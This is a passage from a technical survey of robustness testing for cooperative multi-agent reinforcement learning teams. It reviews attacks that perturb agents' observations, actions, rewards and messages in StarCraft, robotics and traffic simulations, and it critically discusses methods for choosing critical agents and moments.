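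‖m′ − m‖₂ ≤ Δ.

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two messages. The budget Δ limits the total change, while ε limits the change to each entry. The test changes the messages that one victim receives but leaves its own sensors intact, so it shows how much the agent relies on its teammates' messages.

### MARLSafe, an early combined test

Before 2022, attacks on cooperative teams were almost entirely limited to observations. Guo and colleagues introduced MARLSafe, which they describe as the first framework to test a team's robustness to changes in state, action and reward together. They argued that a team is robust only if it passes all three tests, because an attacker can choose the weakest point.

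Guo and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO teams on two StarCraft II maps, one with five units a side and the other with eleven marines a side. The state test perturbed the agents' observations using FGSM with ε = 0.05. The reward test reversed the largest 10% of rewards during training. In the action test, they trained the first agent as a "traitor" to make its own team lose while the other agents' policies stayed fixed.

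| Test | QMIX, 5 units | MAPPO, 5 units | QMIX, 11 marines | MAPPO, 11 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| State | 9.4% | 65.6% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Action | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |

Each win rate comes from only 32 battles, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 9%. The drops are still far too large to be chance. MAPPO was much more robust than QMIX in the state test, although the individual agents' networks have the same structure in both. Guo and colleagues suspected that the extra network used in centralised training was responsible, but did not test this.

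The teams also failed in different ways. In the state test, the agents kept fighting but without coordination. After training with reversed rewards, they ran away, because the largest rewards come from damaging and killing enemies, and reversing them taught the agents to avoid both. The QMIX team of eleven marines killed no enemies and lost about two marines per battle before time ran out.

The traitor's behaviour led its teammates into bad decisions. It hid behind them while they fought and moved forward only after they had died. A team of ten trained marines can beat eleven enemy marines almost every time, so losing one fighter should not be enough to lose the battle. This comparison is indirect because the ten marines had trained for that map, but it suggests that a hostile or badly malfunctioning teammate can do more damage than a missing one.

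### Defining robustness and resilience

Researchers have often used "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. Li and colleagues separate the two by timing. Robustness concerns performance while a perturbation lasts, and resilience concerns recovery after it has ended. Let u be a perturbation drawn from a set U of possible ones. The robustness of a joint policy π is

J_robust(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with u active throughout the episode,

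where E is the average over perturbations, starting states and any randomness in the run. The resilience of π is

J_resilience(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from a disturbed state s_u and with no further perturbation.

To measure resilience, a tester disturbs the team for a while, records the state it ends up in and starts a new episode from there. Suppose a team normally scores 100, scores 70 with noisy sensors and scores 90 when it starts from a position the noise left it in. It keeps 70% of its normal score under the noise and recovers to 90% afterwards. Even a good policy can get a low resilience score, because the perturbation may leave the team in a position from which no policy could do well.

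Two teams of simulated drones illustrate the difference. One could fly to its goals from disturbed positions, but under constant observation noise it drifted away from them, so it was resilient without being robust. The other reached its goal in an environment with extra obstacles. When it started from a disturbed state close to the goal, it accelerated too hard, overshot and struggled to settle. This team was robust to the obstacles but not resilient. (The paper's appendix labels the two cases the wrong way round.)

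Li and colleagues think the agents could not distinguish similar-looking situations that called for different actions. The second team had usually approached its goal from far away, where hard acceleration was the right choice.

### A study of 13 kinds of uncertainty

Li and colleagues used these definitions in the largest study described here. They trained teams on 18 tasks in four simulated environments:

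- pairs of robot hands that push, stack, throw and catch objects
- groups of drones that fly to targets and avoid collisions
- traffic signals and convoys of cars
- solar power equipment that keeps the voltage in an electricity grid within limits, with 6 to 38 agents

They call these "real-world environments" because they model real robots or use real data, but all the tests ran in simulation.

Each team faced 13 kinds of uncertainty. Six of these perturbed observations, using random noise, a gradient attack or a trained attacker, applied to either every agent or one. Another six perturbed actions, using random actions, the worst available actions or a trained adversary, again applied to either every agent or one. The last changed the environment's parameters. The budget ε was generally 0.1 when the perturbation affected all agents and 0.2 when it affected one.

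The study also varied 15 hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Changing one at a time gave 34 versions of the training setup. The study evaluated each trained team 27 times, once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. With five random seeds and 18 tasks, this makes 5 × 18 × 27 × 34 = 82,620 experiments, counting each evaluation as one.

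#### When good cooperation helps

Teams that scored well in undisturbed tests also tended to be robust and resilient under mild perturbations, but this connection weakened almost linearly as the perturbations did more damage. Developers usually pick the team with the best undisturbed score. That works reasonably well if they expect small faults, but the score is a much weaker guide to how a team will handle serious ones.

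Part of the correlation comes from how robustness is measured. J_robust is the team's raw return under perturbation, so it would equal the normal score if the perturbation were zero, and it stays close to that score when the perturbation is very small. Dividing each perturbed score by the team's normal score would better show whether good teams also lose a smaller share of their performance.

#### One test does not stand in for another

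Robustness to one kind of perturbation did not reliably carry over to others. Scores in the observation tests tended to agree with one another, as did scores in the action tests, but scores from different groups agreed significantly less. Agreement was also significantly lower between tests that perturbed every agent and tests that perturbed a single agent.

Li and colleagues describe these scores as "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that the correlations are lower, not that they are zero. Even so, testers cannot assume that a team that copes with noisy sensors will also cope with faulty motors. A team that handles a little noise in every agent may also fail when one agent is badly disturbed, because that agent's teammates then have to compensate for behaviour they never encountered in training.

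The algorithms also had different weaknesses. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, perhaps because MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO teams, and teams trained with a related method called HAPPO, coped better with disturbed observations.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critic. This explanation is less convincing because MADDPG also has a centralised critic.

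#### Gains from training settings alone

Hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues then chose the best settings for each task and compared the results with the defaults:

| Measure | Average gain, standard training | Average gain, with ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed cooperation | 52.60% | 89.43% |
| Robustness | 34.78% | 65.83% |
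| Resilience | 60.34% | 82.96% |

ERNIE is a training method designed to make teams robust, but the large gains in the last column mean that even such a method can do poorly with badly chosen settings. A comparison between a new robust method and a standard one may therefore reflect how carefully each was tuned.

These gains probably overstate what a developer would get on new tests. Li and colleagues chose the settings with the highest combined scores on cooperation, robustness and resilience, then reported the improvement in those same scores. Their version of early stopping similarly selects the network that had the best combined score during training, so its combined score cannot be lower than the final network's. On average, early stopping raised robustness by 13.62%, but cooperation and resilience by less than 3% each.

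Some of the other advice also depends on the task. On average, teams did better when the critic learned faster than the agents' policies, and MAPPO and HAPPO teams benefited from more exploration. Teams did worse with two standard techniques: GAE, which estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt, which rescales the values the critic learns. But in simulated robots with many joints, turning off either technique sharply reduced MAPPO's score.

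Parameter sharing shows the same pattern. It hurt teams whose agents had different jobs but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents were alike. On a StarCraft map with three marines on each side, giving each agent its own network cut the team's reward from 18.62 to 11.58.

Settings can also interact. Li and colleagues found that leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets a small signal through for negative inputs, improved results when they changed it alone, but its contribution was slightly negative in their analysis of combined settings. A faster critic and early stopping helped in both analyses.

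The study leaves out VDN and QMIX because most of its tasks need continuous control. It therefore cannot show whether the same settings would help the QMIX teams that did badly in MARLSafe's state test.

### Disagreement without access to the agents

Most of the strongest attacks above require access to the agents' networks or extensive training. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) examines how much a tester can do without either. Its Misalign attack uses only the agents' observations, which it changes so that the agents disagree about their surroundings.

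Agents in the same place usually see related things, so one agent's observation helps to predict another's. Andam and colleagues train a network f to predict each observation oᵢ from all the others, o₋ᵢ. They then use PGD to find the perturbations that make the predictions worst:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ + δ₋ᵢ) − (oᵢ + δᵢ)‖², with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

In StarCraft, for example, if each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, the team splits its fire, even though each agent's choice is reasonable given what it sees.

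A second attack adds a fixed pattern to each agent's observation without reading the observation. The patterns are chosen to be orthogonal to each other, so they shift the agents' observations in unrelated directions.

Andam and colleagues ran tests on 22 tasks from a food-collecting game, a simulated warehouse and StarCraft. Observations from just 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare the Misalign attack. In several tasks it did at least as much damage as an attack that also recorded the agents' actions and trained a copy of their policy. On two StarCraft maps it did almost as much damage as an attack with full access to the networks. The fixed patterns worked well in the food game and the warehouse, but on three of the six StarCraft maps they were hardly better than random noise.

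The food game gives the clearest evidence that coordination is the weak point. It has ordinary versions and cooperative versions in which all the agents must act together to collect each piece of food. Returns fell faster in the cooperative versions. With ε = 0.25, the Misalign attack also lengthened cooperative episodes more:

| Grid and view | Longer episodes, ordinary version | Longer episodes, cooperative version |
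|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid visible | 76% | 189% |
| 8 × 8, two squares visible | 44% | 152% |
| 10 × 10, whole grid visible | 29% | 42% |
| 10 × 10, two squares visible | 21% | 69% |

Andam and colleagues argue that testers should measure such delays as well as the return, because a team that finishes late may waste energy and time even if it completes the task. At some smaller budgets, however, the attack made episodes slightly shorter.

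Disagreement is harmful only in some tasks. In the example with two landmarks, suppose each agent goes to whichever landmark looks closer. If the tester shifts both agents' views so that the left landmark looks closer, both go left and collide. If the tester makes the left landmark look closer to agent 1 and the right one look closer to agent 2, they go to different landmarks, as the task requires. The Misalign attack therefore suits tasks where agents must choose the same target, while giving all agents the same wrong information may work better where they must choose different ones.

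### Changed messages to one agent

Messages can help agents agree, but they can also spread faults. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) changed some of the messages that a single agent received. They had full access to the networks, but they attacked during only part of each episode and limited the size of each change to Δ = 1. They also developed ways to choose which agent to attack and when, which are discussed in later sections.

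They compared two kinds of communication. In one, agents send each other their whole observations. In the other, agents learn to choose from a few short messages. The difference was greatest in a traffic game with four junctions and up to 20 cars:

| Communication | Collisions per episode, undisturbed | Collisions per episode, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole observations | 0.14 | 22.0 |
| Short learned messages | 0.16 | 0.67 |

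In this game, wrong messages to one car at a time were enough to cause crashes that also involved other cars.

The short messages may look safer partly because of how Standen and colleagues set the budget. Each message is two numbers, each either 1 or −1, so any two different messages are at least 2 apart. A budget of 1 moves a message only halfway to another valid one. A radio fault that replaced one valid message with another would be a larger change than any in this test.

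An attack can also change an agent's actions without doing much harm to the team. In the traffic game, some attacks changed the victim's action every time, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to at most 0.17 per episode. The timing of the wrong action matters, and teammates can often compensate for it.

In a navigation game, five of the eight attacks raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0 when they targeted a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues conclude that the team had learned a good but suboptimal strategy, and that the forced changes sometimes led to a better one. If a perturbed team beats its normal score, the tester has found a weakness in its training.

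### Do worst-case attacks predict ordinary faults?

Sensors rarely fail in exactly the way that does the most harm. Developers therefore need to know whether a team's performance under deliberate attacks helps predict its performance when dirt, wear or bad weather degrades its sensors.

Worst-case testing is useful because if the team's return stays above the failure threshold θ under the worst perturbation within a budget ε, it stays above θ under every other perturbation within that budget, including ordinary noise. To draw this conclusion, the tester must have found the true worst case, which gradient searches cannot guarantee. The conclusion also covers only faults within the budget, and a sensor that stops working and reports zeros may be far outside it.

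In experiments by Li and colleagues, scores under random noise, gradient attacks and trained attackers agreed more with each other than with scores from other kinds of perturbation. An attack on the observations may therefore be a fair guide to how a team ranks under ordinary sensor noise, even if it exaggerates the drop in score.

Training against deliberate attacks can also help with other types of fault. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained teams against changes to observations and actions that disrupt the agents' interaction. These teams also outperformed others when some agents were missing. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) made agents malfunction at critical moments in training, either at random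 or in the worst possible way. This improved robustness in four environments.

The main argument against testing with attacks is that a failure under attack does not show how likely failure is in normal use. In the earlier example with twelve inputs, random errors of fixed size would match the exact pattern chosen by FGSM once in 4,096 attempts. With 105 inputs, they would almost never match it. In the earlier StarCraft tests, teams lost far fewer battles when random agents' actions were overridden at random times than under an attack that also targeted likely helpers.

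A team trained to withstand attacks may pass the hardest tests but perform worse under ordinary conditions. Phan and colleagues found that agents trained alongside many antagonists became cautious because they couldn't tell which teammates to trust. In the eight-agent factory, fewer of these agents finished their tasks when they worked with normally trained partners.

Research on single agents supports the same conclusion. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) studied agents that play Atari games from screen images, and found that those trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the image were more sensitive to low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across it. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) found harmful changes by more natural means, without access to the network, and reported that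 ordinary training produced more robust policies than the leading methods of training against attacks. These results may not hold for teams, where a teammate may correct an agent's error or make it worse.

On balance, worst-case attacks are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting how often those weaknesses will cause failures. To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs random faults with realistic sizes and frequencies, ideally taken from records of real equipment. Li, Phan, Andam and their colleagues compared deliberate attacks with random disturbances in simulators, so their random tests are only as realistic as the disturbances they chose.

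## Finding the agent whose error hurts the team most

A tester who disturbs only one or two agents at a time has to choose which ones. The critical agent is the one whose wrong action would hurt the team most at a given time step. In StarCraft, this may be a unit that is holding off several enemies, and a few seconds later it may be a different unit. Disturbing a dead unit has no effect on the battle.

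### The limits of a fixed victim

In 2020, Lin and colleagues chose their victim in advance. On a StarCraft map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, they always attacked the same Stalker. They reasoned that a real attacker might gain access to only one machine in a distributed system. What they varied was how to choose its wrong actions. In one experiment, they overrode the Stalker's actions directly for 500 battles per method:

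| How the researchers chose the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest Q-value according to the Stalker itself | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The team lost almost every battle even when the Stalker acted at random, so it depended heavily on this agent. But the experiment doesn't show whether a Zealot's errors would have been worse, or which agent mattered most at each stage of the battle. If a tester makes the same agent fail every time and the team still wins, the tester knows little about what would happen if one of the other four failed.

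Switching victims at random doesn't solve the problem. In *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested teams of agents that control simulated robots, including a six-joint runner with one agent per joint. They trained a model to predict the robot's next state, then looked for small changes to the victims' observations that would bring that state close to a known bad one. A second network gave each agent a weight, and they chose the agents with the highest weights as victims.

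On the six-joint runner, this learned choice lowered the team's reward by 33% more than attacks on fixed agents and 80% more than attacks on random ones. It also did 35% more damage than a greedy rule, which tried every set of victims at each step and kept the one that brought the predicted state closest to failure. In most tests, the random and greedy choices did less damage than attacking the best fixed victim. Since the greedy rule tried every option, closeness to failure at the next step seems to be a poor guide to the damage over a whole episode.

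### How RTCA searches for victims and actions

Zhou and Liu estimate the effect on the team's future reward instead. Their method, RTCA, selects both the victims and their wrong actions at every time step. They call it the first robustness testing framework with varying victims, although Pham and colleagues' method also varies them. If V is the set of victims, RTCA looks for

the V and **a**_V that minimise Q̃(s, **a**_V, **a**₋V),

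where **a**_V is the victims' joint action, **a**₋V contains the actions that the other agents would normally take, and Q̃ is an estimate of the team's future reward. The tester sets the number of victims, M.

An invented example shows why the search has to use the team's value. Two teammates, agents 1 and 2, are in a fight. Agent 2 is shielding agent 1 but cannot see it. Both normally attack, which gives a team value of 18. Their own Q-values for attacking are 10 and 9, respectively.

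| Wrong action | Agent's own Q-value | Team value if the other agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 retreats | 6 | 15 |
| Agent 1 stops | 4 | 16 |
| Agent 2 retreats | 7 | 8 |
| Agent 2 stops | 5 | 13 |

Agent 1's stopping has the lowest Q-value in the table, but it reduces the team's reward by only 2. The most harmful action is agent 2's retreat, which reduces the reward by 10. Agent 2 still gives retreating a higher Q-value than stopping, because retreating looks fairly safe based on its observations.

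With two victims, the tester has to consider their actions together. Suppose that agent 1 does more harm by retreating than by stopping when it is the only victim. If both agents retreat, they can still protect each other, and the team value is 12. If agent 1 stops while agent 2 retreats, the value is 5. In this example, agent 1 stops in the worst pair of actions, even though retreating is more harmful when it is the only victim.

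RTCA finds such combinations by differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly modifies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. A candidate consists of 2M numbers, an agent and an action for each victim. The search goes as follows:

1. Create 400 random candidates and calculate Q̃ for each.
2. For each candidate, pick three others, D₁, D₂ and D₃, and calculate the mutant D₁ + F(D₂ − D₃), with F = 0.5.
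3. Take some entries from the mutant and the rest from the old candidate. This mixture is the new candidate.
4. Keep the new candidate if it has a lower Q̃ than the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then return the candidate with the lowest Q̃.

Suppose there is one victim and the three candidates are (agent 2, action 5), (agent 6, action 9) and (agent 4, action 3). The mutant is (2, 5) + 0.5 × [(6, 9) − (4, 3)] = (3, 8), or agent 3 taking action 8. The numbering of agents and actions is arbitrary, so half the difference between agents 6 and 4 has no meaning. The large population and step 4 probably contribute more to the search's success than this arithmetic does.

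Differential evolution needs only the output of Q̃, not its gradients, so it works with discrete actions and any kind of value function. For a small team with one victim, though, a tester could simply check every option. With eight units on each side, a StarCraft agent has at most 14 actions, which gives at most 8 × 14 = 112 options, fewer than the number of evaluations in the first step of RTCA. Two victims give up to 5,488 options and three give up to 153,664, so differential evolution becomes more useful as the number of victims, M, grows.

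### Estimating the cost of a wrong action

The joint action-value that QMIX and VDN learn in training is a poor basis for this search. Developers usually discard it once training ends. It also assumes that all the agents choose their best actions, so it can be inaccurate when one of them doesn't.

These estimates have a further problem. Neither ever falls when one agent's Q-value rises, so for any agent, the action with the lowest Q-value also gives the lowest team value. In the example above, neither method could show that agent 2's retreat is worse than its stopping. This would also explain why two rows in Lin and colleagues' table are almost the same. Whether they used QMIX's estimate or the Stalker's own, the Stalker walked out of sight and stayed there. The trained policy did more harm by hiding until its teammates were nearly beaten, then approaching the enemy and usually dying too.

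Zhou and Liu train a new estimate with Sarsa, a learning rule named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action:

Q̃(s, **a**) ← Q̃(s, **a**) + α [ r + γ Q̃(s′, **a′**) − Q̃(s, **a**) ]

Here **a′** is the joint action the team takes next, whereas Q-learning would use the best available action. The agents' policies stay fixed, but some of their actions are random, so the data include mistakes and their consequences.

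Zhou and Liu write that RTCA requires no training, but the tester must train Q̃. Unlike a trained adversary, one Q̃ works for any set of victims. Q̃ is also limited because it estimates how much a wrong action hurts the team if the team then returns to its usual behaviour, whereas RTCA keeps perturbing agents at every step.

Replacing VDN's own training-time estimate with Q̃ in the search lowered the VDN team's win rate from 42% to 6% on a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots a side. Replacing QMIX's estimate lowered the QMIX team's win rate from 48% to 32%. QMIX may do better than VDN because its mixing network can give some agents more influence than others, depending on the state.

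Finally, RTCA perturbs each victim's observation to make the victim take the chosen action. It uses one step of FGSM, with a loss that makes the chosen action more likely and the victim's normal action less likely. The victim may still do something else if the required change exceeds the perturbation budget.

### Results in StarCraft

Zhou and Liu limited each perturbation to 0.1 and ran 32 episodes per test. They compared RTCA with methods that picked a new victim at random at every step. Plain FGSM tries only to change the victim's action. PAAD first trains a "director" to choose harmful joint actions for the whole team, then perturbs the victims to bring them about. With one victim at a time, the win rates were:

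| Map and training | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | PAAD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines, QMIX | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 8 marines, VDN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, QMIX | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, VDN | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, QMIX | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
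| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, VDN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots, QMIX | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

RTCA was clearly the strongest attack against both teams of three Stalkers and five Zealots. One battle changes the win rate by about three percentage points, so the drop from 0.42 under FGSM to 0.06 under RTCA is much too large to be luck. Both attacks use the same kind of perturbation with the same budget, so the difference comes from how RTCA chooses the victim and its action.

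PAAD did more damage than RTCA to the QMIX marines, and both FGSM and PAAD did more than RTCA to the VDN team of two Stalkers and three Zealots, though each gap is only one to three battles. Zhou and Liu suggest that choosing a marine at random often hits a critical agent because the marines all do the same job.

Their explanation for the VDN team is less convincing. They say the team played poorly, which made Q̃ inaccurate, but the team won 90% of its undisturbed battles, more than the VDN team against which RTCA worked best.

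Random noise had little effect. The largest drop in win rate was from 84% to 74%, and with two victims the same team won 87% of battles, more than it did undisturbed. Zhou and Liu conclude that some noise helps the agents, but these differences also amount to only a few battles. Another method, ATLA, trains a MAPPO adversary to produce the perturbed observations directly, and in most tests it did little more harm than noise. The adversary has to choose every entry of every agent's observation, a far larger set of options than a few agents and actions.

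When two agents were attacked, choosing them carefully mattered less. Against the VDN team of three Stalkers and five Zealots, FGSM and PAAD both cut the win rate to 0.03, and RTCA cut it to zero. Finding the critical agent is most useful for testing whether the team can survive a single faulty member.

Another test suggests that RTCA's results depend heavily on Q̃. Zhou and Liu attacked VDN teams using a Q̃ learned from QMIX teams. The VDN marines' win rate fell to 0.29, compared with 0.68 when Q̃ was learned from their own battles. RTCA had therefore missed much of that team's weakness because its original estimate was poor. A high win rate under RTCA is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has checked Q̃, for example by forcing some of the chosen actions and comparing the results with the predictions.

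### Measuring importance with random actions

RTCA evaluates an agent by its worst action. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much the team's reward changes when an agent acts at random.

The EMAI method trains a masking agent for each member of the team. At every step, the masking agent either leaves that member's action alone or replaces it with a random one. The masking agents learn to randomise as many actions as they can while keeping the team's total reward close to its usual level, which the researchers estimate from 500 undisturbed games. The agents whose actions they rarely randomise are the important ones. EMAI needs no access to the tested agents' networks.

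The two definitions can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent has ten actions, one of which would lose the team 18 points while the others would lose it nothing. A second agent has ten actions that would each lose the team 3 points. The first agent is more critical when judged by its worst action, but the second is more critical when actions are random, because it would lose the team 3 points on average and the first only 1.8. A tester who wants to imitate a motor that moves unpredictably might prefer EMAI's definition, while RTCA's suits a search for the worst case.

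In seven tasks, attacks guided by EMAI did 14% to 289% more damage than attacks guided by other explanation methods. EMAI can also identify lazy agents, because randomising their actions hardly changes the reward.

### Learning whom to perturb without the networks

RTCA's final step requires the victims' networks. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) replaces them with imitations. Its method, AdapAM, has two parts.

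The first part is a selection policy. One network takes the state as input and selects an agent, and a second takes the state and the chosen agent and selects a harmful action. Splitting the decision makes the search easier. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the team's reward multiplied by −1, so it can learn to choose actions that hurt the team less now but more later.

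The second part makes the victim take the chosen action. The researchers train a proxy agent to behave much like the real agent, using records of what each agent observed and did. They also train a second network to distinguish the proxy's actions from the real agent's, and train the proxy to produce actions that this network mistakes for the real agent's. They then use the proxy's gradients to find a small change in the observation that leads to the harmful action, and apply the same change to the real agent's observation.

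They compared AdapAM with four other attacks in eight environments, perturbing the team at every time step. Two of the attacks used a fixed victim: AMI controlled its actions directly, while Lin and colleagues' method changed its observations. AMCA, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a way to find critical agents in continuous action spaces, combines differential evolution with gradient information. The last attack added random perturbations to every agent's observations. Six of the environments have win rates:

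| Task | No attack | Fixed victim, actions | Fixed victim, observations | AMCA | AdapAM | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | 100% | 17% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 100% | 25% | 32% | 17% | 0% | 6% |
| StarCraft, 24 mixed units | 100% | 36% | 43% | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 94% | 39% | 47% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
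| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 16% | 21% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the observations of well-chosen agents did more damage than taking complete control of a fixed agent. In Simple Spread, AdapAM lowered the reward from −547 to −1,059, while Lin and colleagues' method lowered it to −968. Training for robustness didn't help much. A team of eight marines that had trained against varied attacks won 94% of its battles when undisturbed but none under AdapAM.

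On the two maps with the largest teams, perturbing all agents worked better than perturbing one at a time. A single agent matters less in a team of 27, but the comparison was also unequal. The attack on all agents changed some observation entries by 0.31 to 0.40, while AdapAM's largest changes were 0.10 to 0.19. The larger changes also explain why random perturbations did so much damage here and so little in Zhou and Liu's tests, where the limit was 0.1 and at most two agents were perturbed.

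AdapAM doesn't need access to the tested agents' networks, but its selection policy uses the full state of the environment and the team's reward. The attacker must also be able to control the chosen agent's actions while training the policy. A developer with a simulator can easily meet these conditions, but an outside tester who has only recordings cannot.

### Teams with hundreds of agents

An attacker can choose eight agents to attack from a team of 64 in about 4.4 billion ways. Li, Mao and colleagues proved in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that finding the set whose errors hurt the team most is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

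They studied teams of 50 to 400 agents in which the chosen agents stay under hostile control for a whole episode. To measure the damage exactly, a tester would have to train a new adversary for every possible set. Their method, VAI, estimates it from records of normal runs instead. It starts from the agent's usual value and subtracts a penalty proportional to

εᵢ + ξ + εᵢξ,

where εᵢ is how far the adversary controls agent i, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the average control over the whole team. The last term allows for an agent's own failure and its teammates' failures making each other worse. VAI then adds victims one at a time, choosing each either greedily or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

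The estimates correlated closely with the results of real attacks, at 0.97 in a battle game and 0.91 in a taxi game. VAI found more damaging sets of victims than all the other methods in 17 of 18 tests. The exception was a taxi task with 100 agents and 16 victims, in which RTCA did slightly better than the rest. RTCA's differential evolution was often little better than a random choice. In a battle with 64 agents and eight victims, the team scored 301 when RTCA chose the victims, 298 when they were random and 282 with VAI's better version.

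The critical agents were where a developer might expect them. In the battle game they stood on the side facing the enemy, and in the taxi game they were near the centre of the map, where most passengers were. A rule that picked the agents with the most neighbours did badly in the battle game because it favoured those in the middle of the crowd, away from the fighting.

### Allowing for teammates' compensation

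RTCA searches for the victims' worst actions while keeping the other agents' actions fixed, so it may choose an action that teammates can easily make up for. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) includes the teammates' response in the calculation. It studies teams that learn to maximise a reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit.

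Their MinMax attack looks for the victims' actions that raise the predicted safety cost most after the other agents have done their best to lower it:

max over **a**_V, min over **ν**, of Q_c(s, **a**_V, **a**₋V + **ν**), with ‖νⱼ‖₂ ≤ ασⱼ.

Q_c predicts the future safety cost, and νⱼ is the change that unperturbed agent j makes to its action. The limit on νⱼ depends on σⱼ, which measures how much agent j's actions normally vary, and on a setting α. The attack alternates between improving the teammates' response and making the victims' actions more harmful, then perturbs the victims' observations to produce those actions.

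Suppose one wrong action would raise the team's loss to 10, but teammates could then reduce it to 3. Another would raise it only to 7, but teammates could reduce it only to 6. A search that ignores compensation by teammates picks the first action, while MinMax picks the second.

Zhu and colleagues tested teams trained with four safe-learning algorithms. In a simulated task with six agents controlling robot hands, they perturbed three agents with a budget of 0.06. The average safety costs per episode were:

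| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Attack without compensation | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |

Allowing for compensation raised the cost in all four cases, but by only 6% to 26%, and the results varied a lot between episodes. For MAPPO-Lag, the standard deviation was more than 9 for both attacks. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised the cost about as much as MinMax did.

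The rewards differ more clearly. Random noise lowered the reward of those two teams, while all four teams earned slightly more under MinMax than they did undisturbed. An oracle that checks only the return would therefore pass the MinMax runs even though the agents had become less safe.

Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the increase in cost from a one-step attack on m agents:

increase ≤ 2m²εLc × (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

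Here ε is the perturbation budget, L limits how fast an agent's action probabilities change with its observation, c limits one agent's influence on the cost, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The factor m appears twice because the change in the team's behaviour can grow with each extra victim, and the victims together can have m times as much influence on the cost. Doubling the number of victims therefore quadruples the limit, while doubling the budget only doubles it.

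Going from one victim to three multiplies the limit by nine, but under MinMax the measured increase over the undisturbed cost grew by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the training algorithm.

The model of compensation is approximate because it lets teammates respond within the same time step, while the real agents act simultaneously and can react only afterwards. In a driving task at an intersection, the attack was strongest when α was between 0.04 and 0.06, so assuming too much help from teammates can also make the search worse.

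Zhu and colleagues chose the victims at random, so their results don't show which agents were critical. A tester could find out by repeating the calculation for every possible set of victims. There are 20 ways to choose three victims from six agents. At the reported 0.6 seconds per set, testing them all would take about 12 seconds per time step.

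## Finding the moments when an error matters most

A tester who knows which agent to disturb still has to decide when. A critical state is a situation in which a wrong action has an unusually large effect on the result. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm while the ball is at the far side of the screen but loses the point when the ball is about to arrive.

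Testers look for critical states because they learn little from disturbing a team at every step. Almost any team fails under those conditions, and testers can't tell from the failure which moments were dangerous. Even a few perturbations can be timed in many ways. With three perturbations in a 25-step episode, there are 2,300 possible sets of steps. If any one of ten agents can be the victim at each of those steps, there are 2.3 million options.

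### Two measures from single-agent research

Early methods for timing attacks dealt with single agents playing Atari video games. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a different group from the one that attacked the Stalker, reasoned that a trained agent strongly prefers one action when the choice matters. They measured the gap between its most and least preferred actions:

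c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

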